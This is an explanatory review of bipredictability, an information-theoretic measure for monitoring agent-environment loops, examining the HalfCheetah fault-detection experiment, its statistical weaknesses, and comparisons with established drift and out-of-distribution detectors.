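A robot's movement changes what its sensors register next, whereas a classifier's diagnosis doesn't change the next patient's X-ray. There is usually no list of correct movements to check the robot's against, so its operator can't count errors the way the clinic does. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) propose monitoring the whole loop of what an agent observes, does and observes next. Their measure, bipredictability (P), describes how well these parts predict one another and needs no labels or access to the model's internals.

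### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable's value is. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ p(x)

A constant has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin 1 bit, and a choice between four equally likely values 2 bits. Entropy is lower when some values are more common than others. At the clinic, 80% of patients have no rash, so the presence of a rash has an entropy of 0.72 bits.

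The joint entropy H(X,Y) treats each combination of X and Y as one value. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) − H(X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

MI(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Mutual information is zero if X and Y are independent, and it can't exceed the entropy of either. In the clinic's reference data, the rash and the disease each have an entropy of 0.72 bits, and their joint entropy is 1.29 bits. Their mutual information is therefore 0.72 + 0.72 − 1.29 = 0.15 bits, so knowing whether a patient has a rash removes about a fifth of the uncertainty about the disease.

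### Bipredictability

Let S be the agent's observation, A its action and S' the next observation. Bipredictability is

P = MI(S,A;S') / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S'))

The numerator is the information that the current observation and action together give about the next observation. The denominator is the sum of the uncertainties in all three. If the next observation is independent of the current observation and action, P is 0.

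Suppose a toy robot moves on a ring of four squares. In each trial, it starts on a random square and moves one square left or right at random. The starting square has an entropy of 2 bits, the direction 1 bit and the new square 2 bits, for a total of 5 bits. The starting square and direction determine the new square, so the mutual information is 2 bits and P is 2/5, or 0.4. If the floor becomes slippery and the robot ends up on a random square in half of the trials, the mutual information falls to 0.45 bits and P to 0.09.

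P measures how predictable the loop is, so it doesn't respond to a fault that makes the loop work differently than it did in training but leaves it equally predictable. If someone crosses the robot's wires so that it goes left when it should go right, the new square is as predictable as before and P stays at 0.4.

### Why P cannot exceed one half

The mutual information can't exceed H(S'). It also can't exceed H(S,A), which is at most H(S) + H(A). Adding the two limits gives

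2 · MI(S,A;S') ≤ H(S) + H(A) + H(S')

so P is at most 0.5. In a companion paper, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, give the full derivation and show that an analogous measure for entangled quantum systems can reach 1.

P reaches 0.5 only if the observation and action are independent, together determine the next observation, and can both be recovered from it. For example, suppose a display shows a random 0 or 1, an agent presses one of two buttons at random, and the next display shows both the old digit and the button pressed. The entropies of the digit, the button and the next display are 1, 1 and 2 bits, and the mutual information is 2 bits, so P is 2/4 = 0.5.

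Now suppose the agent always presses the button that matches the digit. The next display then contains only 1 bit, and P falls to 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3. Hafez and colleagues call this loss the "informational cost of agency". They argue that when actions depend on observations, part of the total uncertainty goes into that dependence and can't contribute to predicting the outcome. They therefore expect P to be below 0.5 for every responsive agent.

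### Forward and backward uncertainty

Two further measures describe what remains unpredictable in each direction, and a third takes their difference:

H_f = H(S'|S,A)

H_b = H(S,A|S')

ΔH = H_f − H_b

Forward uncertainty, H_f, is the uncertainty about the next observation given the current observation and action. Backward uncertainty, H_b, is the uncertainty about the current observation and action given the next observation. On the dry floor, the randomly moving robot has an H_f of 0. Its H_b is 1 bit because it could have reached its new square from either side, so ΔH is −1.

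Hafez and colleagues want to use these measures to locate a fault. They interpret a rise in H_f as a sign that the environment has become less predictable, and a rise in H_b as a sign that the agent's different actions no longer lead to results that can be told apart.

### The Information Digital Twin

The Information Digital Twin (IDT) is the monitor that computes these measures while the agent runs. A digital twin is usually a computer model of a physical system that runs alongside it, but this one models only the statistics of the loop. It works in five steps:

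1. Rescale each variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and sort its values into three bins of equal width.
2. Group the variables by body part and join their bin numbers into symbols for S, A and S'.
3. Count the symbols in a window of 300 time steps and compute P, H_f, H_b and ΔH from their frequencies. Then move the window forward by 50 steps and repeat.
4. Record each measure's mean and standard deviation during a period of normal operation.
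5. Raise an alarm when any of the four measures is more than three standard deviations from its mean.

The alarm responds to rises in P as well as falls, because Hafez and colleagues consider a rise a sign that the agent's behaviour has become rigid. The design also includes a stage that would respond to alarms by filtering the agent's observations or damping its actions, but they have not tested it.

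### The HalfCheetah experiment

Hafez and colleagues tested the IDT on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. In HalfCheetah, the reward is mainly for running fast. Each observation consists of 17 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and each action sets the torque of six motors. The researchers trained 11 agents with the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm and 10 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then froze the parameters of all 21.

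Each test ran for 50 episodes of 1,000 steps. The first 14 episodes provided the baseline, and a perturbation began in the fifteenth. There were eight perturbations:

- random noise of 1%, 3% or 4% on the actions
- random noise of 1% or 3% on the observations
- a force of 5 or 10 newtons on the torso
- 10% stronger gravity

The researchers tested every agent with every perturbation, for a total of 168 trials. For comparison, they also averaged the reward over the same windows and applied the same three-standard-deviation rule to the averages.

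| Measure | Perturbations detected | Median delay, in windows |
|---|---|---|
| IDT, any of the four measures | 89.3% | 42 |
| P | 73.2% | 74 |
| H_f | 70.8% | 69 |
| H_b | 69.6% | 75 |
| ΔH | 69.0% | 67 |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 |

A new window starts every 50 steps, so the median delay is about 2,100 steps (two episodes) for the IDT and about 9,200 steps (nine episodes) for the reward. Detection rates varied a lot between agents, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points for the IDT and 26 for the reward.

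In the headline comparison, the IDT can raise an alarm on any of four measures, while the reward is a single measure. Comparing P alone with the reward is fairer, and P still does better, by 73.2% to 44.0%. But this advantage may not apply to both kinds of agent. For SAC agents, the perturbations moved the individual information measures by about one baseline standard deviation on average, compared with 0.6 for the reward. For PPO agents, the individual measures and the reward all moved by about 0.5. Hafez and colleagues attribute the IDT's better result on PPO agents to the combination of four measures.

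The experiment also treats every perturbation as something a monitor should detect. Hafez and colleagues describe cases in which 1% observation noise changed P and H_f but left the reward within its normal range. They call this "silent degradation" and regard the alarm as an early warning. However, if the reward stays normal for the remaining 36 episodes, there was no later failure in that trial, and the reward monitor was correct not to raise an alarm for harmful shift.

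The number of agents behind the detection rates is unclear. According to the theory paper, the team excluded five agents from the detection analyses because their rewards were unstable even before the perturbation. That would leave 16 agents and 128 trials, but the paper's results cover 21 agents and 168 trials.

Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the complete IDT in only one environment. They chose the window length by trial and error and did not optimise the alarm threshold for each perturbation. They have not shown that the four measures can identify the cause of a fault. Every trial also contained a perturbation, so the experiment did not measure how often the IDT raises alarms on normal data outside the baseline period.

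Four further checks, derived here from the definitions and the published figures, help in judging these results. They are not findings by Hafez and colleagues.

### How many detections could be chance?

The 36 episodes after the start of a perturbation contain 36,000 steps, enough for 120 windows of 300 steps that don't overlap. If a measure follows a bell curve and nothing has changed, it lies more than three standard deviations from its mean in 0.27% of windows. If the windows are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in a run is

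1 − 0.9973¹²⁰ = 0.28

This is the problem of repeated testing described earlier. With four independent measures, there are 480 chances for an alarm:

1 − 0.9973⁴⁸⁰ = 0.73

The IDT's four measures are not independent, because they all come from the same counts, so on these assumptions its chance of a false alarm is between 28% and 73%. Checking about 720 overlapping windows rather than 120 separate ones raises this chance, as does estimating the mean and standard deviation from a baseline equivalent to only about 47 separate windows. The measures may not follow a bell curve, which could raise or lower the chance.

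A detection rate of 89.3% is hard to interpret if up to 73% of runs would have triggered an alarm anyway. If chance alarms are equally common with and without a perturbation, the observed rates imply that P detects 63% of the perturbations that chance alone would have missed, and the reward 23%. For the combined IDT, the figure would be 61% if the four measures were independent. Under these assumptions, P's advantage over the reward would be real, but adding the other three measures would raise the detection rate only through extra false alarms.

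The short delays are better evidence that the IDT responds to the perturbations. If all its alarms were due to chance and the four measures were independent, the median delay for alarms within a run would be about 250 windows. The overlap between windows would shorten that delay, but probably not to the observed 42.

A simple, direct test would be to run the 21 agents for another 36 episodes without a perturbation and count the alarms. The researchers could then set the thresholds for the IDT and the reward to the same false alarm rate and compare the two detection rates again.

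### What the difference between the uncertainties measures

The second check concerns ΔH. Writing both uncertainties in terms of joint entropies gives

ΔH = [H(S,A,S') − H(S,A)] − [H(S,A,S') − H(S')] = H(S') − H(S,A)

The joint entropy of the observation, action and next observation cancels out of ΔH, leaving no term for how well the observation and action predict the next observation. An alarm from ΔH alone is therefore not evidence that this coupling has changed.

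In a continuous stream, ΔH has an even simpler meaning. The next observations in a window are the same series as the observations, shifted by one step, so the two lists share 299 of their 300 entries. Their entropies can differ by at most about 0.06 bits within an episode. With H(S') ≈ H(S),

ΔH ≈ H(S) − H(S,A) = −H(A|S)

ΔH measures how unpredictable the action is to someone who knows the observation. The HalfCheetah agents had an average ΔH of −0.56 bits, so about 0.56 bits of uncertainty about the binned action remained once the observation was known. *The Informational Cost of Agency* takes the negative value to mean that outcomes are harder to predict than their causes. But it defines ΔH so that a negative value means outcomes are easier to predict than their causes, which is also the interpretation in the theory paper.

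Hafez and colleagues also treat a nonzero ΔH as a mark of agency, and the theory paper makes it one of three conditions. The other two are that the observation must not fully determine the action, and that the action must change what happens next beyond what the observation already predicts. The randomly moving robot, whose ΔH is −1, meets all three. A robot that always goes right from squares 1 and 3 and left from squares 2 and 4 meets none of them, even though it responds to its position, because its square already determines both its action and its next square. Its ΔH is 0.

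The same approximation limits how well the IDT can locate a fault, because it implies

H_b ≈ H_f + H(A|S)

Anything that makes outcomes less predictable raises both uncertainties equally, unless it also changes how the agent chooses its actions. When the random robot's floor becomes slippery, H_f rises from 0 to 1.55 bits and H_b from 1 to 2.55 bits. An operator who took the rise in H_b as a sign of a faulty agent would inspect the robot when the floor had changed. ΔH stays at −1, so an alarm based on it would not go off.

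An alarm from ΔH can still be useful, since a robot whose actions have become more erratic may well have a problem. But the operator could detect more erratic actions by monitoring H(A|S) directly.

### Does responding to observations lower P?

The third check concerns the informational cost of agency. The mutual information can't exceed H(S'). If H(S) = H(S'), as is nearly true in a stream, dividing this limit by the sum of the three entropies gives

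P ≤ 1 / (2 + H(A)/H(S))

The ceiling is 0.5 if the actions never vary, 0.4 if they have half the entropy of the observations, and 1/3 if all three entropies are equal. It depends on how varied the actions are, not on whether they respond to the observations. The responsive robot has the same entropies as the random one, and its new square is just as predictable, so both have a P of 0.4.

In the display example, responding to observations lowered P because the next observation had twice the entropy of the first. The action could have added information, but copying the digit added none. In a stream, each next observation becomes the current one, so the next observation can't keep having higher entropy than the current one. H(S,A) is always at least H(S), so when H(S) equals H(S'), the limit is set by H(S'), and a dependence between S and A doesn't tighten it.

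The average P of 0.33 for HalfCheetah therefore doesn't show that responsiveness lowers P. Any variation in the actions would push the ceiling below 0.5, even if the agent ignored its observations. The team compares HalfCheetah with a simulated double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, which has a P of about 0.48. But a pendulum takes no actions, so H(A) is 0 and its ceiling is 0.5. A better control would be a HalfCheetah that receives a prerecorded sequence of torques regardless of its position.

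The data also can't confirm the limit of 0.5, because the limit follows from the definition and holds for every set of frequencies, including those of random numbers.

Hafez and colleagues argue further that agents of very different kinds converge on a P of about 1/3, citing work on language models and image classifiers as well. Their own earlier experiment is a counterexample. Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025), in *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target and published the entropies. After 200,000 steps, S and S' each had an entropy of 4.44 bits, A had 6.68 bits, and the mutual information was 1.93 bits. P was therefore

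1.93 / (4.44 + 6.68 + 4.44) = 0.12

The formula above gives a ceiling of 0.29 for this arm, because its actions varied more than its observations. It could not have reached 1/3 even if its movements had been perfectly predictable. These counts accumulated over all of training, so they mix early and late behaviour, but they give no evidence for a universal value of 1/3.

### When almost every symbol occurs only once

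The last check concerns the estimates themselves. Suppose that in a window of 300 steps, every observation symbol, every action symbol and every next-observation symbol occurs only once. Each entropy computed from the frequencies is then log₂ 300 = 8.23 bits. Every pair of observation and action also has exactly one successor, so the estimated mutual information is 8.23 bits too. This gives

P = 8.23 / (3 × 8.23) = 1/3

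For a system without actions, the same calculation gives exactly 1/2. These values are close to the reported 0.33 for the runner and 0.48 for the pendulum, but in this case they would not reflect anything about the agent or the physics. Shuffling the next observations at random would destroy any real coupling, but P would not change because each pair would still have exactly one successor.

Less extreme versions of the problem also inflate the mutual information estimate. If two unrelated variables each have ten equally likely values, the estimate from 300 samples averages about 0.2 bits, although the true value is zero.

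For the pendulum, the reported figures rule out this explanation. In the first of two sets of simulations, P was 0.476 and H_f was 0.173 bits. Since H(S) and H(S') are nearly equal,

P = (H(S) − H_f) / (2 H(S))

which gives an H(S) of about 3.6 bits. The second set gives about 2.4 bits. Both are far below 8.23, so the symbols repeated often. A likelier reason for the high P is the sampling rate. The researchers recorded the pendulum every millisecond, and in so short a time it usually stays in the same bins. The next symbol is then easy to predict, but the same would be true of any slowly changing signal, even a random one.

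For HalfCheetah, the reported ΔH of −0.56 rules out the extreme case in which every symbol is unique, because H(S') and H(S,A) would then both be 8.23 bits and ΔH would be 0. It is also unlikely that only the pairs of observation and action are unique. Given the reported P and ΔH, the actions would then need an entropy of about 7.7 bits, close to the roughly 7.9 bits expected from 300 random draws from all 3⁶ = 729 action symbols (six torques with three bins each). A trained runner repeats its stride, so its actions are probably much less varied than random draws.

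A milder distortion remains possible because seventeen observation variables with three bins each allow 3¹⁷ (about 129 million) symbols, while a window contains only 300 steps. Symbols built from one leg's three torques would repeat much more often, since only 27 combinations are possible.

Hafez and colleagues give practical reasons for their discretisation. They report that grouping the variables by body part keeps the number of combinations manageable, and that estimates from 300 steps are reliable with three bins but not with four. When each bin held the same number of values, the measures were "flat" and "uninformative".

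These observations show that the results depend on the binning, and the second fits the suspected problem. Bins with equal numbers of values spread the data as evenly as possible, so symbols repeat less often. If nearly all symbols were unique, P would stay close to 1/3 whatever happened to the agent, and its graph would be flat.

The robot arm may show the same effect. Its mutual information fell from 3.15 bits out of a possible 3.39 in the first 5,000 steps of training to 1.93 out of a possible 4.44 after 200,000 steps. Reid and colleagues attribute the fall to the arm replacing exploratory movements with a few efficient ones. But their counts accumulated during training, so the early figure came from far less data and was probably more inflated. The fall is also hard to reconcile with the theory paper, which treats a rise in this mutual information as the mark of learning. The arm had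 clearly learned, since it needed about 450 steps to finish an episode at the start and about four at the end.

Two members of the group, Hafez and Nazeri, have since adopted stricter rules. They applied P to conversations with language models in *Bi-Predictability* (2026), but their work from September 2026 uses other measures. It corrects some of its entropy estimates for small samples and treats a result as unmeasurable if there are fewer than about three samples per combination of symbols that occurs. The correction alone would not solve the problem of unique symbols, because it would raise every entropy by the same 0.72 bits and leave P at 1/3. The minimum sample size would help, because it would allow at most about 100 different combinations of observation, action and next observation in a 300-step window of HalfCheetah.

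Hafez and Nazeri also compare each result with the one they get after shuffling the actions among moments with the same observation symbol. A similar test could show how much of HalfCheetah's P reflects real coupling. Researchers would shuffle the next observations within each window and recompute P. If P fell from 0.33 to nearly 0, the original value would mostly reflect real coupling. If it fell only to 0.25, about three quarters of the original value would come from having too little data.

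## How coupling-based monitoring compares with the established methods

The case for coupling-based monitoring is based partly on the weaknesses of older monitors. Hafez and colleagues cite ODIN, WILDS and DriftLens as examples of methods that flag inputs that "look unfamiliar", whereas reward monitoring flags bad outcomes. They call both approaches reactive and write that both respond only after degradation has accumulated. However, their experiment compared the Information Digital Twin (IDT) only with reward monitoring. No later direct comparison with ODIN, DriftLens or any other shift detector is known.

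Some of the criticism is mistaken. WILDS is a collection of test data, not a monitor. ODIN scores each image as it arrives, without having to accumulate data, whereas the IDT needs 300 steps to fill its first window. The criticism is correct, however, that none of these methods accounts for how an agent's actions affect what it observes next. Without a direct experimental comparison, small invented examples can at least show which faults each kind of monitor could detect in principle.

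### A switch that stops working and a switch that works backwards

Suppose an agent watches a lamp and, at each step, either presses a switch or leaves it alone, with equal probability. Pressing the switch turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. Let S be 1 if the lamp is on, A be 1 if the agent presses the switch, and S' be the lamp's next state. Then

S' = S XOR A

which means that S' is 1 if exactly one of S and A is 1. Each variable has an entropy of 1 bit, and S and A together determine S', so bipredictability (P) is 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3.

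A loose wire now makes the lamp go on and off at random. The lamp is still on half the time, so a monitor that checks only the observations would find nothing. A monitor that compared the lamp's new state with only its old state, or with only the switch, would also find nothing, because neither predicted the new state on its own even before the wire came loose. Only the old state, the switch and the new state together reveal the fault, and P falls from 1/3 to 0.

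Next, suppose an electrician repairs the wire but connects the switch backwards, so that the lamp changes only when the agent leaves the switch alone:

S' = NOT (S XOR A)

As with the robot's crossed wires in the previous section, every action now has the opposite effect, but P is back to normal. The forward and backward uncertainties are again 0 and 1 bit, so none of the IDT's four measures would differ from normal. In a real robot, a fault like this would often have further effects, such as making the robot fall, which might change P.

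A one-step prediction-error monitor would detect the backwards switch immediately, because its predictions would be wrong every time after the faulty repair. This kind of monitor learns from normal operation to predict the next observation from the current observation and action, and it raises an alarm when its predictions are too far off.

The table adds a harmless change, in which a second lamp that was always off and is irrelevant to the agent's task starts to flicker at random. The last column shows maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), one of the two-sample tests described earlier, computed on whole transitions (S, A, S') with a kernel that is 1 for identical transitions and 0 for different ones.

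| Situation | Each variable alone | P | Wrong predictions | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Unchanged | 0.33 | 0% | 0 |
| Lamp goes on and off at random | Unchanged | 0 | 50% | 0.125 |
| Switch works backwards | Unchanged | 0.33 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Irrelevant second lamp flickers | Changed | 0.20 | 50% | 0.19 |

MMD detects both faults once it receives actions and outcomes as well as observations. Any advantage P has over input monitors in these examples therefore comes from recording whole transitions, not from the formula for P. In practice, successive transitions are not independent, so shuffling them would give p-values that are too small. An operator would have to set the threshold using normal runs instead.

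The flickering lamp changes every measure in the table, although the agent can do its task as well as before. Monitoring reward would correctly show no change.

### Why prediction error and P give different answers

The IDT counts frequencies afresh in each window, so it measures how predictable the current rule is but never compares that rule with the old one. A prediction-error monitor keeps the old rule fixed. If its model assigns a probability to each possible next observation, and "surprise" is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, then

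average surprise = H(S'|S,A) + mismatch

where the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the outcome it expects. When the lamp is random, its average surprise is 1 + 2.3 = 3.3 bits. When the switch works backwards, the surprise is 0 + 6.6 = 6.6 bits. The first term is the forward uncertainty, which the IDT also measures. The second has no counterpart in the IDT.

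The numerator of P is H(S') − H(S'|S,A), so it depends on how well the observation and action predict what comes next. In their theory paper, Hafez and colleagues nevertheless distinguish P from prediction error, arguing that prediction error measures only the environment's influence on the agent, while P measures mutual coupling. But the numerator is a mutual information, which is symmetric, so the same number describes both directions.

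P has the practical advantage of needing no trained model of the environment. A poor model makes large errors even when nothing is wrong, and training a good one takes a lot of data from normal operation.

### Classifiers without a loop

A tumour classifier labels an image but doesn't observe any result of its answer, so there is no S'. Using the next patient's image as S' wouldn't help because, if patients are unrelated, P would be 0 whether the classifier worked or not.

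The confirmed diagnosis might seem a better choice, but then the monitor needs labels, and P still doesn't measure whether the classifier is right. A classifier's answer usually depends only on its input, so adding the answer gives no extra information about the diagnosis:

MI(S,A;S') = MI(S;S')

In the clinic's reference data, this mutual information is 0.15 bits and each of the three entropies is 0.72 bits, so P is 0.07. If a software error swapped the classifier's two answers, its accuracy would fall from 84% to 16%, but P would stay at 0.07. Measuring accuracy on the same labels would detect the fault at once.

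Hafez and colleagues nevertheless cite image classifiers as support for their theory. In a 2025 study of convolutional networks, Nazeri and Hafez detected noisy images with 90% accuracy and no false positives, using entropies and mutual information, the components of P, rather than P itself. The result suggests that these statistics can reveal noise, but it can't show that classifiers have the same P as other agents.

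### Prediction failure in seven simulated environments

Researchers were already monitoring transitions in reinforcement learning before anyone proposed coupling. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built tests from seven common environments, including a version of HalfCheetah. They recorded 10,000 normal runs in each environment and 1,000 runs for each of eight faults, which began at random times. Four faults affected the sensors, for example by adding noise or setting some readings to zero. The other four changed the dynamics through wind, gravity or the agent's own parts. They avoided faults that made the agent fail soon afterwards, because a crash is easy to detect.

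Their best detector used five recurrent neural networks, which have a memory of earlier observations. Each network generated eight possible next observations, and the anomaly score was the average distance between these 40 predictions and the actual observation. To decide when to raise an alarm, they used the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, which adds up the amounts by which scores exceed their normal level:

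g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k)

where e_t is the current score, ν its normal average and k a small allowance for chance. An alarm follows when g_t passes a threshold.

For changed dynamics in HalfCheetah, the detector had an AUROC of 0.83, an average delay of 2.7 steps and a false alarm rate of 10%. Across all seven environments, it raised false alarms at 7% to 17% of normal time points. Danesh and Fern consider these rates far too high for practical use and call for an improvement by orders of magnitude.

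A high false alarm rate also makes a short delay weaker evidence of good detection. The weakest of their four models, a random forest, had a delay of 10.5 steps on the same faults and a false alarm rate of 14%. If its false alarms were scattered at random, one would occur about every seven steps even without a fault. They probably come in clusters, which would make the gaps between clusters longer.

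Comparing these delays with the IDT's median of about 2,100 steps would therefore be misleading. A false alarm rate of 10% per step would produce about 3,600 false flags in 36,000 normal steps, while the IDT's threshold is much stricter.

Danesh and Fern's networks predict from past observations and don't receive the actions. In the lamp example, they would miss both faults, because the lamp's earlier states don't predict the next one. Leaving out the actions matters less for a trained agent, whose actions usually follow closely from what it observes. Predicting one step ahead also worked worse for slow sensor drift than predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead.

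### DEXTER and faults that persist

A smudge on a robot's camera distorts many images in a row in the same way. Earlier tests mostly used noise that was independent at each step or a constant change such as stronger gravity. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, designed tests in which the amount of noise stayed the same but its pattern over time changed. Before the change, each noise value was independent of the others. Afterwards, it followed one of two rules:

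one-step correlation: Y_t = φ · Y_{t−1} + random term

two-step correlation: Y_t = φ · Y_{t−2} + random term

The DEXTER detector takes the last ten observations and computes many statistics for each sensor, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then divides the data with random splits. Unusual cases take fewer splits to separate from the rest, so they get higher anomaly scores. DEXTER+C adds CUSUM and sets the threshold so that about 1% of held-out normal episodes trigger an alarm.

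Nasvytis and colleagues compared DEXTER with the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023. PEDM predicts the next state from the current state and action and uses the prediction error as its score. PEDM+C applies the same CUSUM rule as DEXTER+C. The table shows some of the results, with detection times in steps. A missed fault counts as the full episode, about 200 steps.

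| Test | PEDM, AUROC | DEXTER, AUROC | PEDM+C, time | DEXTER+C, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations of pure noise, one-step correlation | 0.51 | 0.89 | 200 | 20 |
| Observations of pure noise, two-step correlation | 0.50 | 0.83 | 200 | 28 |
| Pole balanced on a cart, noisy sensors, one-step | 0.60 | 0.89 | 133 | 13 |
| Robot arm, noisy sensors, one-step | 0.84 | 0.91 | 19 | 20 |
| Robot arm, noisy sensors, two-step | 0.51 | 0.63 | 194 | 197 |
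| Pole on a cart, actions slightly rescaled | 0.59 | 0.76 | 153 | 45 |
| Pole on a cart, actions severely rescaled | 0.94 | 0.64 | 2 | 50 |

PEDM did no better than chance on pure noise because the noise changed the order of the individual errors but not their size. On severe faults with the cart, PEDM+C took one to three steps on average to raise an alarm, while DEXTER+C took at least 50. With the robot arm, PEDM had the higher AUROC on four of the five severe faults, but PEDM+C took longer than DEXTER+C to raise an alarm on four of the five. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

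The 1% false alarm rate is a target set on held-out data, not a rate measured during the tests. DEXTER+C's average detection time was between 42 and 54 steps for each of the ten minor faults in the standard tests. The times might be this similar because something other than the fault triggered some of the alarms, and counting alarms in new, normal episodes would help check this.

P could also help to detect the change under one of the two correlation rules. While the noise is independent, each observation does not help to predict the next, and P is 0. With one-step correlation, each observation helps to predict the next, so P rises and the IDT could detect a change that PEDM missed. With two-step correlation, neighbouring observations are still independent, and P stays at 0. DEXTER detected the change in both cases. These predictions for P follow from its definition and assume enough data,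 but no experiment has tested them.

### Eight detectors on a moon lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent lands a small spacecraft. The detectors included PEDM, Mahalanobis distance, CUSUM and one based on statistics of recent observations, which is loosely similar to DEXTER. P was not among them. All eight learned from the same 30 normal runs. The test for each fault used 20 runs of 500 steps, with the fault starting after 166 steps.

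Mittag and colleagues found a flaw in the usual way of measuring AUROC, which compares scores before and after a fault within the same run. The end of a landing differs from its beginning even if nothing goes wrong, so a detector can score well by telling late steps from early ones. One detector, based on how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 0.90 by the usual method, but its AUROC for telling early steps from late ones in normal runs was 0.81. When they compared faulty steps with normal steps at the same point in other runs, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.54, while PEDM's fell only from 0.94 to 0.87. Danesh and Fern also compared steps within runs, so some of their figures may be too high for the same reason.

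The table shows the detector with the best AUROC for each of six faults. The false-positive rate is the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold catches 95% of faulty steps. The delay is measured with a different threshold, set in advance on normal data. A delay of 334 steps means that no alarm came before the end.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
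| Random sensor noise | Statistics of recent observations | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Engine command sticks | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Every movement enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements gradually enlarged | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Observations arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movement enlarged only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

Sensor noise was easy to detect. Late observations were much harder, because each one looks normal and only its timing is wrong. PEDM barely beat chance on the last fault, although it takes the action into account and so should have been well suited to it. The lamp example shows that a prediction-error monitor with a perfect model can detect changed effects of actions, but a monitor whose model was learned from 30 runs may miss them.

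PEDM's long delays come largely from its strict threshold, which is the highest score in the held-out normal data. The detector based on recent observations had nearly the same AUROC as PEDM for enlarged movements (0.899) but raised an alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM.

Small faults were hard to detect even with PEDM. Its AUROC was 0.93 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size but 0.61 when they were 15% larger. The HalfCheetah study used faults as mild as 10% stronger gravity. A monitor that pools 300 steps might detect such faults better than one that scores single steps, so the IDT's results would be impressive if they held up at a known false alarm rate.

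OOD-RL-Bench accepts new detectors, so researchers could test P on the same faults. But they would first have to change the IDT, because its 300-step window is longer than the normal part of each run and almost as long as the faulty part. A short window could also sample only a small fraction of the possible combinations of observation and action. LunarLander has six continuous readings, two yes-or-no readings and four actions, so with three bins for each continuous reading there are 3⁶ × 2² × 4 = 11,664 combinations. All the results come from one agent in one environment, so the detectors may rank differently with other agents or environments.

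### What each method needs, detects and misses

The table brings together the methods from this and earlier sections. "Can detect" means that detection is possible in principle, given enough data.

| Method | Needs | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for single inputs, such as ODIN | The model, and normal data for tuning | An unfamiliar input, as soon as it arrives | Familiar inputs in new proportions, confident errors |
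| Two-sample tests on inputs, DriftLens | Reference data or a summary of them, and a window of new data | A change in the mix of inputs | A change in correct labels or in the effects of actions that leaves the inputs the same |
| Error tracking, such as DDM | Prompt and correct labels | A rise in errors, whatever the cause | Errors in cases that never get a label |
| Confidence and disagreement, such as ATC and D3M | Labelled reference data and an unchanged labelling rule | Inputs on which the model is likely to be wrong | Concept drift, confident errors |
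| Reward | A reward signal during operation | A loss of performance | Faults that have not yet affected performance |
| One-step prediction error, such as PEDM | Observations, actions and a good model of normal dynamics | Random or reversed effects of actions | Small faults that persist over many steps |
| Time-series statistics, such as DEXTER | Sequences of normal observations | Changed patterns over several steps | Changed effects of actions that leave the observations' patterns the same |
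| Bipredictability | Observations, actions, outcomes and a long enough window | Effects of actions that become more or less predictable | Reversed effects that are equally predictable |

Of these methods, only error tracking and reward tracking measure performance directly. The others can all raise alarms about harmless changes. P is most useful where there is a loop but no labels, no dependable reward and no good model of the environment. A remote robot that does varied work might meet these conditions, but a tumour classifier does not, and neither does a simulated runner, because its reward is available at every step.

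### Conversations between language models

A conversation forms a loop because each answer influences the next question. *Token Statistics Reveal Conversational Drift in Multi-turn LLM Interaction* (Hafez and Nazeri, 2026) describes conversations between a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and three "teachers": Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. S was the whole conversation up to the teacher's current prompt, A was the small model's answer and S' was the teacher's next prompt. Hafez and Nazeri computed P from how often each token (a word or part of a word) occurred in these texts. P averaged 0.275 over about 3,660 undisturbed turns.

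They then disturbed some conversations with contradictions, sudden changes of topic or irrelevant remarks. Each of these conversations had 30 normal turns, followed by disturbances at turns 31, 46, 61, 76 and 91. The reported 100% detection rate covers nine tests, one for each combination of three types of disturbance and three teachers. In each test, Hafez and Nazeri compared the average P at the five disturbed turns with the average over the 30 normal ones. This comparison requires knowing which turns were disturbed, but a live monitor would have to detect them. P often returned to normal within one or two turns, so a monitor would have to identify each disturbance from very few values.

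Two established methods also detected all nine, so the experiment does not show that P is more sensitive than they are. One measures the similarity between embeddings of the texts, and the other asks a language model to rate each answer. P's advantage in this experiment is that it takes less computation than either, since it only requires counting tokens.

Across all 4,574 turns, Hafez and Nazeri report that P "aligned" with structural consistency (embedding similarity) in 85% of 34 conditions and with semantic quality (the language model's ratings) in 44%. They count a condition as aligned if the correlation is statistically significant, however weak. In a conversation of 100 turns, a correlation of 0.2 is significant but accounts for only 4% of the variation. Hafez and Nazeri conclude that P measures the structure of a conversation rather than the quality of its answers, and that a fluent,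 highly rated answer can hide a loss of consistency.

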